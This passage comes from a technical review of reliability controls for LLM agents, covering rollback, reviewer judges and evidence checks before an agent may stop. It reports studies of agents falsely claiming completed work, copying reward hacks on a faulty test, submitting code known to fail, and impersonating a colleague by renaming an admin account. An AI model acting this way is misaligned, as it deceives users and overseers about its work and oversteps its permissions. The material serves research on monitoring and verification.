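When an action can't wait, the controller may be able to reverse its effects afterwards. *Fault Tolerance in LangGraph* (Long and Runkle, 2026) gives another flight-booking example, in which the agent reserves a seat, takes payment and issues a ticket. LangGraph retries a step that fails, and if the retries run out, an error handler sends the run to a "compensate" node. That node voids the ticket, refunds the payment and releases the seat, in that order, skipping the reversal of any step that never ran.

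A failed step may still have had an effect. For example, the payment service might charge the card and then lose the connection before replying. Long and Runkle therefore advise compensating for the failed step as well, but their sample code doesn't. It records the failure as "FAILED:process_payment", while the compensate node looks for an exact match for "process_payment", so it would skip the refund.

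Retries can make this worse. According to LangChain's *Fault tolerance*, LangGraph's retry policy allows retries after a timeout, with up to three attempts in total by default. Each attempt could charge the card separately unless they all use the same key. A system that can refund a charge therefore still needs a fixed key for the charge, and the refund needs one too.

Compensation also rarely restores the earlier state exactly. The agent can cancel the Thursday booking, but the passenger's old Tuesday seat may already be gone. Reversing a mistaken refund means charging the passenger's card, and an email can't be unsent.

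Planarian automates compensation for services where a developer has written the undo logic. All requests to the service pass through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the service. The prototype handles changes to SQL databases:

1. The proxy saves the rows that a request will change, makes the change and records which rows it affected. The database treats these three operations as a single transaction, so it completes either all of them or none.
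2. The proxy adds the corresponding undo action to a log.
3. On a rollback, Planarian stops the local processes and applies the undo actions in reverse order, restoring old values and deleting added rows.
4. It then restores the local files and processes and supplies a description of the restored state for the agent's next prompt.

The proxy blocks any request it can't undo. This is safe, but the booking agent could never send a refund unless someone made an exception. Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent uses, and that all local tools run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that it can save and restore.

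Restoring an old value can cause errors in a database that others also change, such as an airline's. Suppose a flight has five free seats and the agent takes one. Another customer takes one more, which leaves three. If the rollback restores the old value of five, the airline will count the other customer's seat as free. The undo action should instead add one seat to the current number.

Guo and colleagues replayed recorded requests from 50 database tasks and found that saving and restoring both local and database state added 3% to the running time. This result measures overhead and doesn't show that agents complete more database tasks with the mechanism. Their largest gain in quality, a score 15 times higher, came in a Mario game, where the agent had no outside service to repair.

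*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that each service an agent uses should accept an identifier for the agent's whole task and be able to revert everything done under it. How long a service should keep those changes reversible is still an open question.

### When later work depends on the discarded step

Even if a controller can restore a step, later work may depend on its old result. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds a meeting time in three people's calendars and sends the invitations. The controller then learns that the calendar data was out of date. It can rerun the calendar step alone, but the new result may not include the time already sent in the invitations.

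DART, their recovery system, allows such a local rollback only if:

- it can identify exactly which step failed;
- the checkpoint belongs to that step, so unrelated work stays in place;
- no later completed step has used the result;
- the rules for the step's outside effects permit going back that far.

DART then restores the latest checkpoint that passes, or reruns the whole task if none does. A full rerun with a live calendar could send a second set of invitations, although Yang and colleagues call full reruns always safe. The fallback therefore also needs fixed identifiers or a way to cancel the old invitations.

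In scheduling runs where later work was already complete, DART recovered every time by repeating one action. A full rerun also succeeded but repeated a median of 25.5 actions, while a restore built on LangGraph's checkpoints failed every time. Across 47 recovery events in five kinds of task, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12. Yang and colleagues found no unsafe rollbacks and no unnecessary blocks, though 35 rollbacks are too few to rule out that several per cent would be unsafe.

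These results depend on considerable preparation. The developer must write the agent as an explicit set of states and transitions, and people must review each step's boundaries and the rules for its outside effects. DART also responds only to visible failures, such as a timeout or a missing input. It would not respond if a refund went to the wrong card and the payment service reported success.

### Where errors enter a run

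The best time for a review depends on when mistakes happen. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the original error in 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering questions. Where they could measure its position, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. The original error was usually a wrong decision or an invented fact, and the agents carried it through several more steps.

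In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 of these runs and acknowledged it but continued anyway in 19. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error from the agents' plans or beliefs. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the belief behind it.

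The study also assessed which controls could have both detected the error and reached the affected part of the system. More than one control could apply to a run.

| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Goals and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| Rules for stalls and stopping | 40% |
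| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Checkpoints and restoration | 1% |

Checkpoints score so low partly because a checkpoint can't detect an error. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, if something else had triggered the restore. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored run would have repeated it.

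Claude annotated every run and made these judgements, and no human has yet checked a sample of them. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place, so the percentages are informed guesses about what might have worked. None of the runs changed a shared or outside system, so the study can't show how often early errors lead to harm there.

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent whose actions a rollback could not fully undo. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to someone else and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent's record would have removed its mistaken belief that Alex had received the question, but the false name would have remained in the company's directory. A review before the renaming could have compared the rename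 request with the task, which gave the agent no reason to edit user accounts.

### Which actions need review before they run

A developer can sort tools by how completely the system can reverse their effects, and by whether other people may act on those effects first:

| Kind of action | Booking example | Before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data | Look up the booking | No review |
| Changes the agent's own files | Save a draft | No review, but save a checkpoint |
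| Changes an outside service and has a tested, free undo | Hold a seat for an hour | No review, but fix the identifier and log the undo |
| Changes an outside service and has a costly or uncertain undo | Move the passenger to Thursday | Code checks the date, fare and airport, and the reviewing model checks the request |
| Has no reliable undo | Send the refund or email the passenger | The same checks, plus a person's approval above a set amount |

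The controller should apply these categories, because an acting model that decides when its own work needs review can skip the review. Reviewing every action isn't a safe default either, since Zhuang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did markedly worse when a safety monitor could veto its actions.

Checking only the final request isn't enough, because errors tend to enter early. A refund request may be well formed but rest on a fare the agent misread ten steps earlier. Just before the review, the controller should refetch the booking and payment records and give them to the reviewing model along with the passenger's original message. An approval should cover one exact request, and the controller should keep the record of its use outside the checkpoints. If the payment service doesn't reply, the controller should look up the refund by its key before retrying.

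## Why reviewers approve unfinished work

A reviewing model may approve unfinished work because it judges badly or because it can't see the relevant facts. For example, if a booking agent reports a refund without having called the refund tool, a careful reviewer can notice that the call is missing from the transcript. But if the payment service cancels the refund after the call, even an excellent reviewer can't tell from the transcript alone.

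### How often agents report work they haven't done

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts false completions in two collections of recorded runs. The larger contains 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark checks whether the final environment state matches the state the task requires, and 1,730 runs failed this check.

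To identify the failed runs that ended in a false claim, Advani searched each closing message for phrases used to report completion, such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and phrases used to admit failure or hand the case over, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A failed run counted as a false completion if its message contained only the first kind, and as an honest failure if it contained only the second. The remaining runs were ambiguous. Human labels agreed with this classification in 91.5% of the 200 runs checked.

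| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False completions | Honest failures | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% of failures | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% of failures | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% of failures | 79% | 18% |

Across all airline and retail runs, successful or not, about one in ten ended in a false completion. The telecom rate was low, possibly because the simulated customer can check the phone independently and contradict a false claim. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom differs from the other domains in other ways and had only 15 false completions.

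The rate of false completions also varied by model. They made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The smaller collection comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents manage a simulated person's email, shopping and payments. These agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so Advani didn't need to search for phrases. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success". The other two gave an explicit report on 1,879 failed runs and reported success on 1,425 of them (76%). They reported success 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of their success reports were false. Both designs ran on older models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and current agents may be more accurate.

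### Judges that had the evidence

Advani next tested whether language models could recognise the false completions. The test used five judges, as researchers usually call reviewing models that grade finished runs. The judges read 295 τ²-bench runs, which included false completions, honest failures and real successes. For each run, the judge assessed whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence.

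Advani measured the judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false completion as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen real success. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a score below 0.5 means the judge usually ranks the pair the wrong way round.

| Judge | Full transcript | Closing message removed | With a checklist | With the task specification |
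|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.494 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.576 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.517 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.522 | Not tested |

No judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt. Telling judges to go through the run turn by turn didn't help much either, and Sonnet scored 0.590 with that instruction. The last column is the most informative because the task specification lists the actions the agent should have taken, so a judge could compare that list with the tool calls in the transcript. A missing refund, for example, would appear as a missing call. Poor judgement therefore seems to explain these errors better than missing evidence does.

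Confident language was one reason judges approved unfinished work. On a 0-to-1 scale, three of the judges rated runs that claimed success as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs that admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. That gap doesn't prove the wording misled them, because the runs could differ in other ways. In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of runs that had admitted failure so that they claimed success, and left the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%). But the closing message doesn't explain everything, because removing it raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640.

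The judges' best score on AppWorld, 0.54, is weaker evidence. The judges saw only the names of the functions the agent had called, not the data it sent or received. The test also compared false completions with honest failures, so every run had failed. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" each time, with the same confidence, would have scored 0.5.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found the opposite error on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Their judge, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, classified 99% of runs as failures. Ranking the runs by the judge's confidence scored 0.433, which is not reliably different from chance, while ranking them by number of steps scored 0.716. They tested only one fairly small judge with one prompt, but they point to a general difficulty. On τ-bench, a successful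 run can end with the same polite handover to a person as an abandoned one, so the tone of the ending is a poor guide to whether the run succeeded or failed.

The earlier estimate that an independent judge could have caught 74% of failed runs by reading the unused evidence therefore looks optimistic, because it depends on the assumption that a judge given the evidence would use it. Advani's judges date from 2024 and 2025, though, and newer ones may use the evidence better.

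### Simple text classifiers

Advani also trained classifiers on labelled runs. The simplest one counts words and pairs of words, then learns how strongly each is associated with a false completion. It scored 0.85 on τ²-bench tasks left out of training. A decision-tree version scored 0.83 there and 0.95 on AppWorld, where the "words" were the names of the functions the agent had called. The tree version takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a call to a judge.

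These classifiers learn patterns that false completions tend to share, such as an AppWorld agent reading a lot of data, changing nothing and reporting success, but they don't verify anything. The τ²-bench results could be circular, because Advani used typical phrases to define false completions. However, removing the 30 most influential terms lowered the score by only 0.001, and a classifier trained without the closing message did almost as well as one trained on that message alone. The AppWorld labels avoid this risk because they don't depend on wording.

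A bigger limitation is that the patterns depend on the domain. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83, but somebody must already have checked the environment to produce those labels. The patterns can also depend on which model plays the customer. Naagarajan and Streif used a text measure that compares a run's wording with that of successful runs, and its score fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when they changed the customer model.

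According to Advani, a classifier that flags 10% of runs for human review catches 72% of false completions, while the best judge catches 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the reported precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false completions, compared with about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false completions, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of them. The AUROC scores are a fairer comparison, and they still favour the classifier. Half of the runs it flagged were fine, so it can help reviewers choose which runs to check first but can't replace the check.

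### Separating missing evidence from poor judgement

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a test that distinguishes the two explanations. A scripted agent works at a simulated customer-support desk that issues refunds, and its script always produces a correct run. A program then copies a run and inserts one fault. For example, the agent may skip the eligibility check, refund an unauthorised amount or add an invented promise to its reply. Since most faulty runs can be compared with the correct run they came from, Mohammadi can calculate:

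```
discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged
               − share of their correct originals flagged
```

Four of the six fault types leave the final reply unchanged. For these types, a judge that read only the request and the reply received the same input for the faulty version as for the correct original. It therefore flagged both exactly as often, at rates from 34% to 76% depending on the type, so these rates are not evidence that it detected the faults. The table shows how the result changed with the evidence, the instruction and the model.

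| Judge | What it read | Instruction | Discrimination on faults absent from the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | Every step | Check each step | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Every step | Check each step | About 0 |

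The judge couldn't detect these faults without the evidence, and even with it, the result depended on the instruction and the model. The smaller judge flagged nearly every real fault, but it also flagged every correct run, so its flags were no help in telling faulty runs from correct ones.

Even the best judge in the table was unreliable at comparing the reply with the steps. The program used four invented promises. The judge caught one of them every time but the other three only once in 42 runs, although it had all the information it needed to notice them. Of the faults in the test, an invented promise is the closest to a false completion, because the reply asserts something that no tool result supports.

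These runs are short, and each contains at most one artificial fault, so the judge's perfect score probably wouldn't carry over to real agents. The judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but with a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of all runs were faulty, nearly half of the judge's alarms would be false.

### When the transcript cannot show the result

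Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, chose a task whose outcome never appears in the transcript. An agent edits a website's sign-up pages to attract more sign-ups. After each round, a simulator calculates how many visitors sign up, based on four features of the site: whether it has a clear call to action, the page size, the number of sign-up steps and the length of the text. An evaluator then accepts the edit or restores the last accepted version. The agent works in an isolated environment and can't reach the simulator.

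Park and Choi kept the agent the same and compared three evaluators:

- Self-review accepted any edit that the agent made and described as an improvement.
- A stronger model read the complete files, the edits and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject an edit unless it found evidence of an improvement.
- A program queried the simulator and accepted an edit only if sign-ups had risen.

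The site started with 33 sign-ups. Each of the three evaluators ran three times for six rounds, for a total of 54 rounds. The agent claimed an improvement in every round, but 56% brought none.

| Evaluator | Edits accepted per run | Accepted edits that brought no improvement | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 6.0 | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| Strong judge | 3.0 | 44% | 100 | 87 |
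| Query to the simulator | 2.7 | 0%, by definition | 113 | 113 |

In one self-review run, the agent removed unnecessary steps and added a clear call to action, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three rounds. It then added a customer quote and other common marketing features. Self-review accepted all of them, and sign-ups fell to 91.

The strong judge was more selective, but 4 of the 9 edits it accepted lowered sign-ups, and it rejected 3 of the 8 that raised them. Its reasons were sensible. It accepted a redesigned header that seemed to make the page clearer, but the larger page reduced sign-ups by 23. It rejected the removal of an email verification step because this would let in unverified users, but the removal raised sign-ups by 7. A real company might well agree with the judge on that edit, because an evaluator that reads the environment can still be wrong if it measures the wrong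 thing.

In a second task, the pages had to meet five written requirements, including an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge could check all of these in the files, and it accepted no unproductive edits. An earlier version of the judge, which received truncated files and no list of changes, was wrong in 17% of its approvals on this task. Self-review still accepted every edit, and half of those edits added nothing.

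This contrast supports the view that the judge's errors came from missing information, but that information was unusual. Nobody can tell from a web page how many visitors will sign up, so companies test their designs on real visitors. The judge had to predict how visitors would respond, while a reviewer of the booking agent only needs to check whether a refund exists.

The experiment is also a small pilot, with one acting model and three runs per evaluator. The error rates depend on the weights that Park and Choi gave the four features. They had planned to count only accepted edits that changed nothing as errors, but later included accepted edits that did harm. Under the original definition, all three evaluators would have had an error rate of zero on the sign-up task. The broader definition makes more sense, but a larger study should set it in advance.

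### Giving the reviewer access to the environment

A developer can give the reviewing model, or judge, tools or replace it with code that reads the environment. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on 516 recorded results from web research, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers rebuilt the final environment so that the judge could inspect it. They scored judges by F1, which combines the share of approvals that are correct with the share of successes that the judge approves. A perfect judge scores 100, and a judge that approves everything scores 67 if half the runs are successes.

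| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not tested |

Giving the same model tools raised its score by about 13 points. A stronger model without tools did almost as well as DeepSeek with them, so a better judge can make up for some missing access. More reasoning helped less reliably, as GPT-5 mini with tools improved from 72.4 to 76.0 at medium effort but fell to 73.8 at high effort. Tools also helped less on database tasks, where the gains were 1.8 and 6.4 points. A judge with database access still has to choose the right query and interpret the result correctly.

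*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with ordinary code for checking agents' work in desktop software. The code read saved files, application databases and other internal data. The judge read the agent's actions, selected the most relevant screenshots and could request more. Both used the same checklist on 120 completed runs, and human annotators gave the reference verdicts. The code agreed with the annotators on 113 runs and the judge on 95.

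Screenshots hide many small errors. An agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or change a field in a panel that is partly closed. In a terminal, the important output may have scrolled out of view. Code can instead read the exact contents of the cell or file.

Writing correct checks took considerable work. Before repairs, the code's results matched the annotators' verdicts only 85.2% of the time, compared with 79% for the judge. Wei and colleagues found many of the faults by running the checks on 450 practice tasks and comparing the results with a language model's verdicts. They differed on 159 tasks. The code was wrong on 76 of these, and an automated procedure repaired 68. A judge that is too unreliable to approve work can still help developers find errors in their checks.

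The benchmark also excluded 17 tasks whose outcomes code couldn't fully verify, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right boxes. The result supports using code to verify tasks where the application stores the answer in a readable form, as it does for a refund.

Judges can do well when the screen shows the result. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best of 30 judges was right on 88% to 95% of runs across five benchmarks of phone tasks. Choosing a judge by its results on the other benchmarks lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points. In some of the remaining errors, judges rejected successful runs because the change was invisible, such as an item deleted from a database.

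In physical tasks, a lenient judge is hard to correct through its prompt. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that control robots and other equipment, finds that judges tend to accept failures as successes in studies that report the direction of error. One judge approved 61 of 101 failed robot runs. In another experiment, a more precise instruction lowered false approvals from 26.1% to zero on a set of video clips, but the judge then recognised only 68.8% of the real successes.

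### What other agents learn from a verdict

A wrong approval can affect more than the run it ends. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They had instructions not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the wrong test pass.

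In most experiments, a script labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. These tests were objective but, like the sign-up count, measured the wrong thing, so the script accepted the cheats and rejected the correct solutions.

Most of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

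Vaid then replaced the automatic label with the verdict of a reviewing model that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a model can be strict when it has the relevant evidence and the violation is easy to recognise. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one (34%) also cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass a test that every honest solution failed.

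Copying also depended on how the earlier cheat was labeled, falling from 96% to 68% when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before an approval than after it. With the warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% did if it was marked as accepted.

The effect could carry over to the next task. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, even though the new problem's record was empty. Agents whose first problem also had an empty record cheated 32% of the time. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so starting each task in a new conversation may remove most of the influence.

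All the tasks were programming problems with a deliberately faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating begins or spreads in deployed systems. They still give developers a reason to keep unverified approvals out of any record that other agents read. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat would stop other agents from copying it. Rolling back both the files and the record would delete the cheat's code, but the note left for the next attempt could still describe how the cheat worked.

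## Requiring evidence before the agent may stop

In the graphs described so far, a verdict of "stop with success" ends the loop whether or not the reviewing model had good grounds for it. A stricter rule lets a model propose that the task is complete, but allows the run to stop only if recorded evidence passes a check. In the review graph with limits, this changes the `check` node:

```
check(record):
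    add 1 to used.rounds
    if verdict is "stop with success":
        reasons = verify(certificate, ledger, contract)
        if reasons is empty:  outcome = "success verified"
        else:                 add reasons to messages; verdict = "continue"
    else if verdict is "give up":
        outcome = "gave up"

    if outcome is empty and a limit has been reached:
        outcome = "limit reached"
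```

The test for limits now comes last, so it also covers proposals that the check has refused.

### The contract, the ledger and the certificate

In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Jason Liu defines one such check, Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT). It compares three documents:

| Document | Who produces it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A trusted author, before the run | The answers the agent must give, what the evidence for each must cover, how many tool results each needs, and the permitted calculations |
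| Ledger | Code that records the tool calls | A receipt for each result, with the tool, the value, what it covers and whether the call succeeded |
| Certificate | The agent, when it proposes to stop | For each answer, its value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that produced it |

The certificate also contains digests of the task description and the ledger. A digest is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and it changes if the data change, so an agent cannot reuse a certificate for another task.

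Ordinary code then makes these checks in order:

1. The digest of the task description matches the trusted one.
2. The task number and the digest of the ledger match.
3. No receipts conflict, every required answer is present, and there are no forbidden extra answers.
4. Every receipt cited for an answer exists, comes from a successful call and has passed validation.
5. The number of receipts is right, and they cover the right entity, attribute and dates.
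6. The contract permits the calculation with exactly these parameters.
7. Repeating the calculation from the receipts gives the stated value, within a set tolerance.

If a check fails or the checker crashes, the code returns "continue" with the reasons. The checker uses only calculations from a fixed list that includes copying, sums, differences and sorting, so it never runs code written by the model. A failed check doesn't show that the task is impossible, so giving up needs a separate rule.

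### Two certificates for one booking

Liu's tasks ask for facts and calculations, so the contracts specify which questions the agent must answer but not the correct answers. A booking agent has to bring about a particular result. If the passenger's booking is B-204, the contract therefore needs an extra column:

| Answer | Evidence | Calculation | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel day | A lookup of B-204 after the change | Copy | Thursday |
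| Refund due | Lookups of B-204 before and after the change | Old fare minus new fare | None |
| Refund paid | A list of refunds for B-204 after the payment | Sum | Same as refund due |

A successful run could produce this ledger and certificate:

```
Ledger
r1   booking lookup   B-204   before the change    Tuesday, €420
r2   booking lookup   B-204   after the change     Thursday, €340
r3   refund list      B-204   after the payment    €80

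Certificate
travel day     Thursday   from r2        copy
refund due     €80        from r1, r2    old fare − new fare
refund paid    €80        from r3        sum
```

Every check passes, and the results match the contract. Adding up the refunds also catches duplicate payments. If the passenger had received €80 twice, the sum would be €160, and a certificate that lists €80 would fail the last check.

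In another run, the airline rejects the change, but the agent issues the refund anyway. It then looks up B-240, the booking of a relative who already has a seat on the Thursday flight, and cites that lookup as r4:

```
r4   booking lookup   B-240   after the change     Thursday, €340

travel day     Thursday   from r4        copy
refund due     €80        from r1, r4    old fare − new fare
refund paid    €80        from r3        sum
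```

The first four checks pass because r4 is a real receipt from a successful call, and the arithmetic is correct. The fifth check fails because r4 covers B-240 and the contract requires B-204. The acting model receives that reason, looks up the right booking and finds that the passenger is still on the Tuesday flight. A reviewing model that read the transcript would have had to notice the difference between two similar booking numbers.

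### Results on prepared cases

Liu first tested ECT on fixed snapshots of runs, where each method only had to decide whether the agent could stop. Each of the 36 tasks had one sound case and eight faulty ones. The faults included a missing answer, a receipt for the wrong entity, a value altered after retrieval and a tool error inside a reply that looked successful.

| Method | Faulty cases approved, of 288 | Sound cases refused, of 36 |
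|---|---|---|
| ECT | 0 | 0 |
| Critic that read the full trace | 56 | 18 |
| Check that knew the correct answers | 144 | 0 |
| Critic core | 252 | 0 |

The critic core is the central part of an existing program for deciding when agents may stop. It settled every case through shortcuts in its code without calling a language model, so its 252 approvals provide little evidence about language models as reviewers. The critic that read the full trace used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is a fairer comparison. It refused half of the sound cases and approved about a fifth of the faulty ones.

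The check that had access to the correct answers approved half of the faulty cases, presumably because those answers were right and only the evidence was bad. A "faulty" case in this study therefore lacks proper support, but its answer may still be right.

ECT earned its perfect score on synthetic tasks, and the test favoured it because Liu designed the faults to break obligations that ECT checks. Removing individual checks confirmed that some were essential. Without the repeated calculation, ECT approved all 36 cases with altered values. Without the check on what the receipts cover, it approved 12 of the 36 cases with the wrong scope, and other checks caught the other 24. The study shows that the checks work as designed, but not what share of real agents' mistakes they would catch.

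### Results in running agents

In the second study, agents could respond to a refusal by correcting the certificate or calling more tools. The main analysis used 22 new synthetic tasks, each run three times from a complete checkpoint and three times from an incomplete one. The agent could make up to four decisions and three further tool calls.

| Method | Stopped too early, of 66 incomplete starts | Supported completions, of 132 runs | Refused, of 66 complete starts | Average turns |
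|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECT | 0 | 97 | 0 | 1.99 |
| Critic core with its controller | 40 | 92 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Critic that read the full trace | 18 | 64 | 21 | 2.34 |

ECT prevented all the premature stops without reducing the number of supported completions. The five extra completions are weak evidence of an improvement, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0 to 9 percentage points. ECT accepted all 66 runs that started with the task already complete, and these account for most of its 97 completions. Of the 66 runs that started with the task incomplete, only 31 led to a supported completion. In the other 35, the check prevented a false completion, but the agent didn't finish the task.

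Compared with the critic core and its controller, ECT used 0.90 more turns and 4,653 more tokens per run. This added about a quarter of a cent, a small cost for protecting an €80 refund. On three kinds of fault that the first study did not include, ECT made no premature stops in 18 runs, while the controller made six. The result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show how ECT handles unexpected errors.

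### Building evidence without a ready contract

ECT needs a contract before the run, and most requests arrive without one. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, use language models to write the contract and gather the evidence. Their system divides the work among six roles:

| Role | Work |
|---|---|
| Extractor | Turns the agent's work into a graph of claims and the claims they depend on |
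| Compiler | Lists the conditions that each claim must meet |
| Critic | Looks for conditions that are missing or too strict |
| Oracle | Proposes ways to check each condition |
| Executor | Runs the checks and saves the evidence |
| Judger | Reviews whether each check was adequate and properly carried out |

The same model can fill all six roles in separate sessions. Ordinary code coordinates them and calculates the final verdict from the reviewed evidence, so no role can approve the work by itself.

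The compiler writes the final contract from the task and information about the starting environment. It has no access to the agent's work or the agent's account of it, so an agent that had only changed the flight couldn't narrow the goal to "change the flight". The system also separates evidence in the record of the run from evidence in the finished environment. In the booking case, the payment service's earlier reply belongs to the record, while a new lookup by the verifier shows the current environment. A result supported only by the record remains "unverified", whereas ECT would accept the earlier reply if its contract allowed it.

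The other verdicts are "verified", "supported", "partial" and "refuted". "Supported" means some of the evidence is limited, and "partial" means the system can't check some conditions. "Refuted" requires conclusive evidence, so a failed or unavailable check doesn't count as proof that the work is wrong.

Sun and colleagues first used these verdicts to choose the best of five recorded runs on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. This method succeeded on 80 tasks, compared with 74 for a method that scored the transcripts with the same model. The choice mattered only on the 36 tasks where some runs had passed and others had failed. Of those, the verdict method succeeded on 30 and transcript scoring on 24.

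Part of that lead may come from the scoring rule. A method got credit if any of its top-ranked runs had passed, so ties helped. A short list of verdicts probably produces more ties than a detailed numerical score.

They then connected the verifier to a working agent. The agent submitted claims as it worked and received any counterexamples the verifier found.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the verifier | Solved only with it | Solved only without it |
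|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym, finding inputs that crash vulnerable software | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

On the first two benchmarks, the controller sent the agent back if it tried to finish without a certificate, up to three times for each final claim. The controller did not do this on CyberGym, so the improvement there must have come from consulting the verifier during the work, or from chance.

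Each version attempted each task only once, and the verifier made runs take about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues did not compare the agent that had a verifier with one that had the same extra computation but no verifier. As in the 2023 debate experiments, some of the gain could come from the extra computation rather than from the review itself.

The verifier also found a fault that a benchmark's tests had missed. The task was to write a fast program that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and its eigenvector, which together must satisfy a given equation. After testing 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one with very large and very small entries for which rounding made the program's answer fail the equation. The benchmark's tests had used only one random matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it looks more like an ordinary numerical bug. The agent had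 detected a similar failure in a later stress test of its own but submitted the program anyway.

### Other completion gates

Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, has a model divide the goal into steps and write an executable test for each one. The code lets the run reach "done" only after these tests have run and passed. Deng proves that the run can't end in a false completion under three assumptions:

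- A test passes only if its condition is true.
- The code provides no way to reach "done" without passing the tests.
- The conditions tested together guarantee the whole goal.

In the proof, reaching "done" means that the tests passed, so their conditions are true, and together those conditions guarantee the goal. The third assumption is the hardest to ensure because a model writes the tests.

Deng compared Goal-Autopilot with Reflexion and with StateFlow, which also organises work into states but doesn't require a test to pass before a task counts as "done". Deng ran each system for 1,050 runs on the same tasks.

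| System | Correct completions | False completions | Share of reported completions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Autopilot | 85 | 10 | 89% |
| Reflexion | 92 | 85 | 52% |
| StateFlow | 293 | 263 | 53% |

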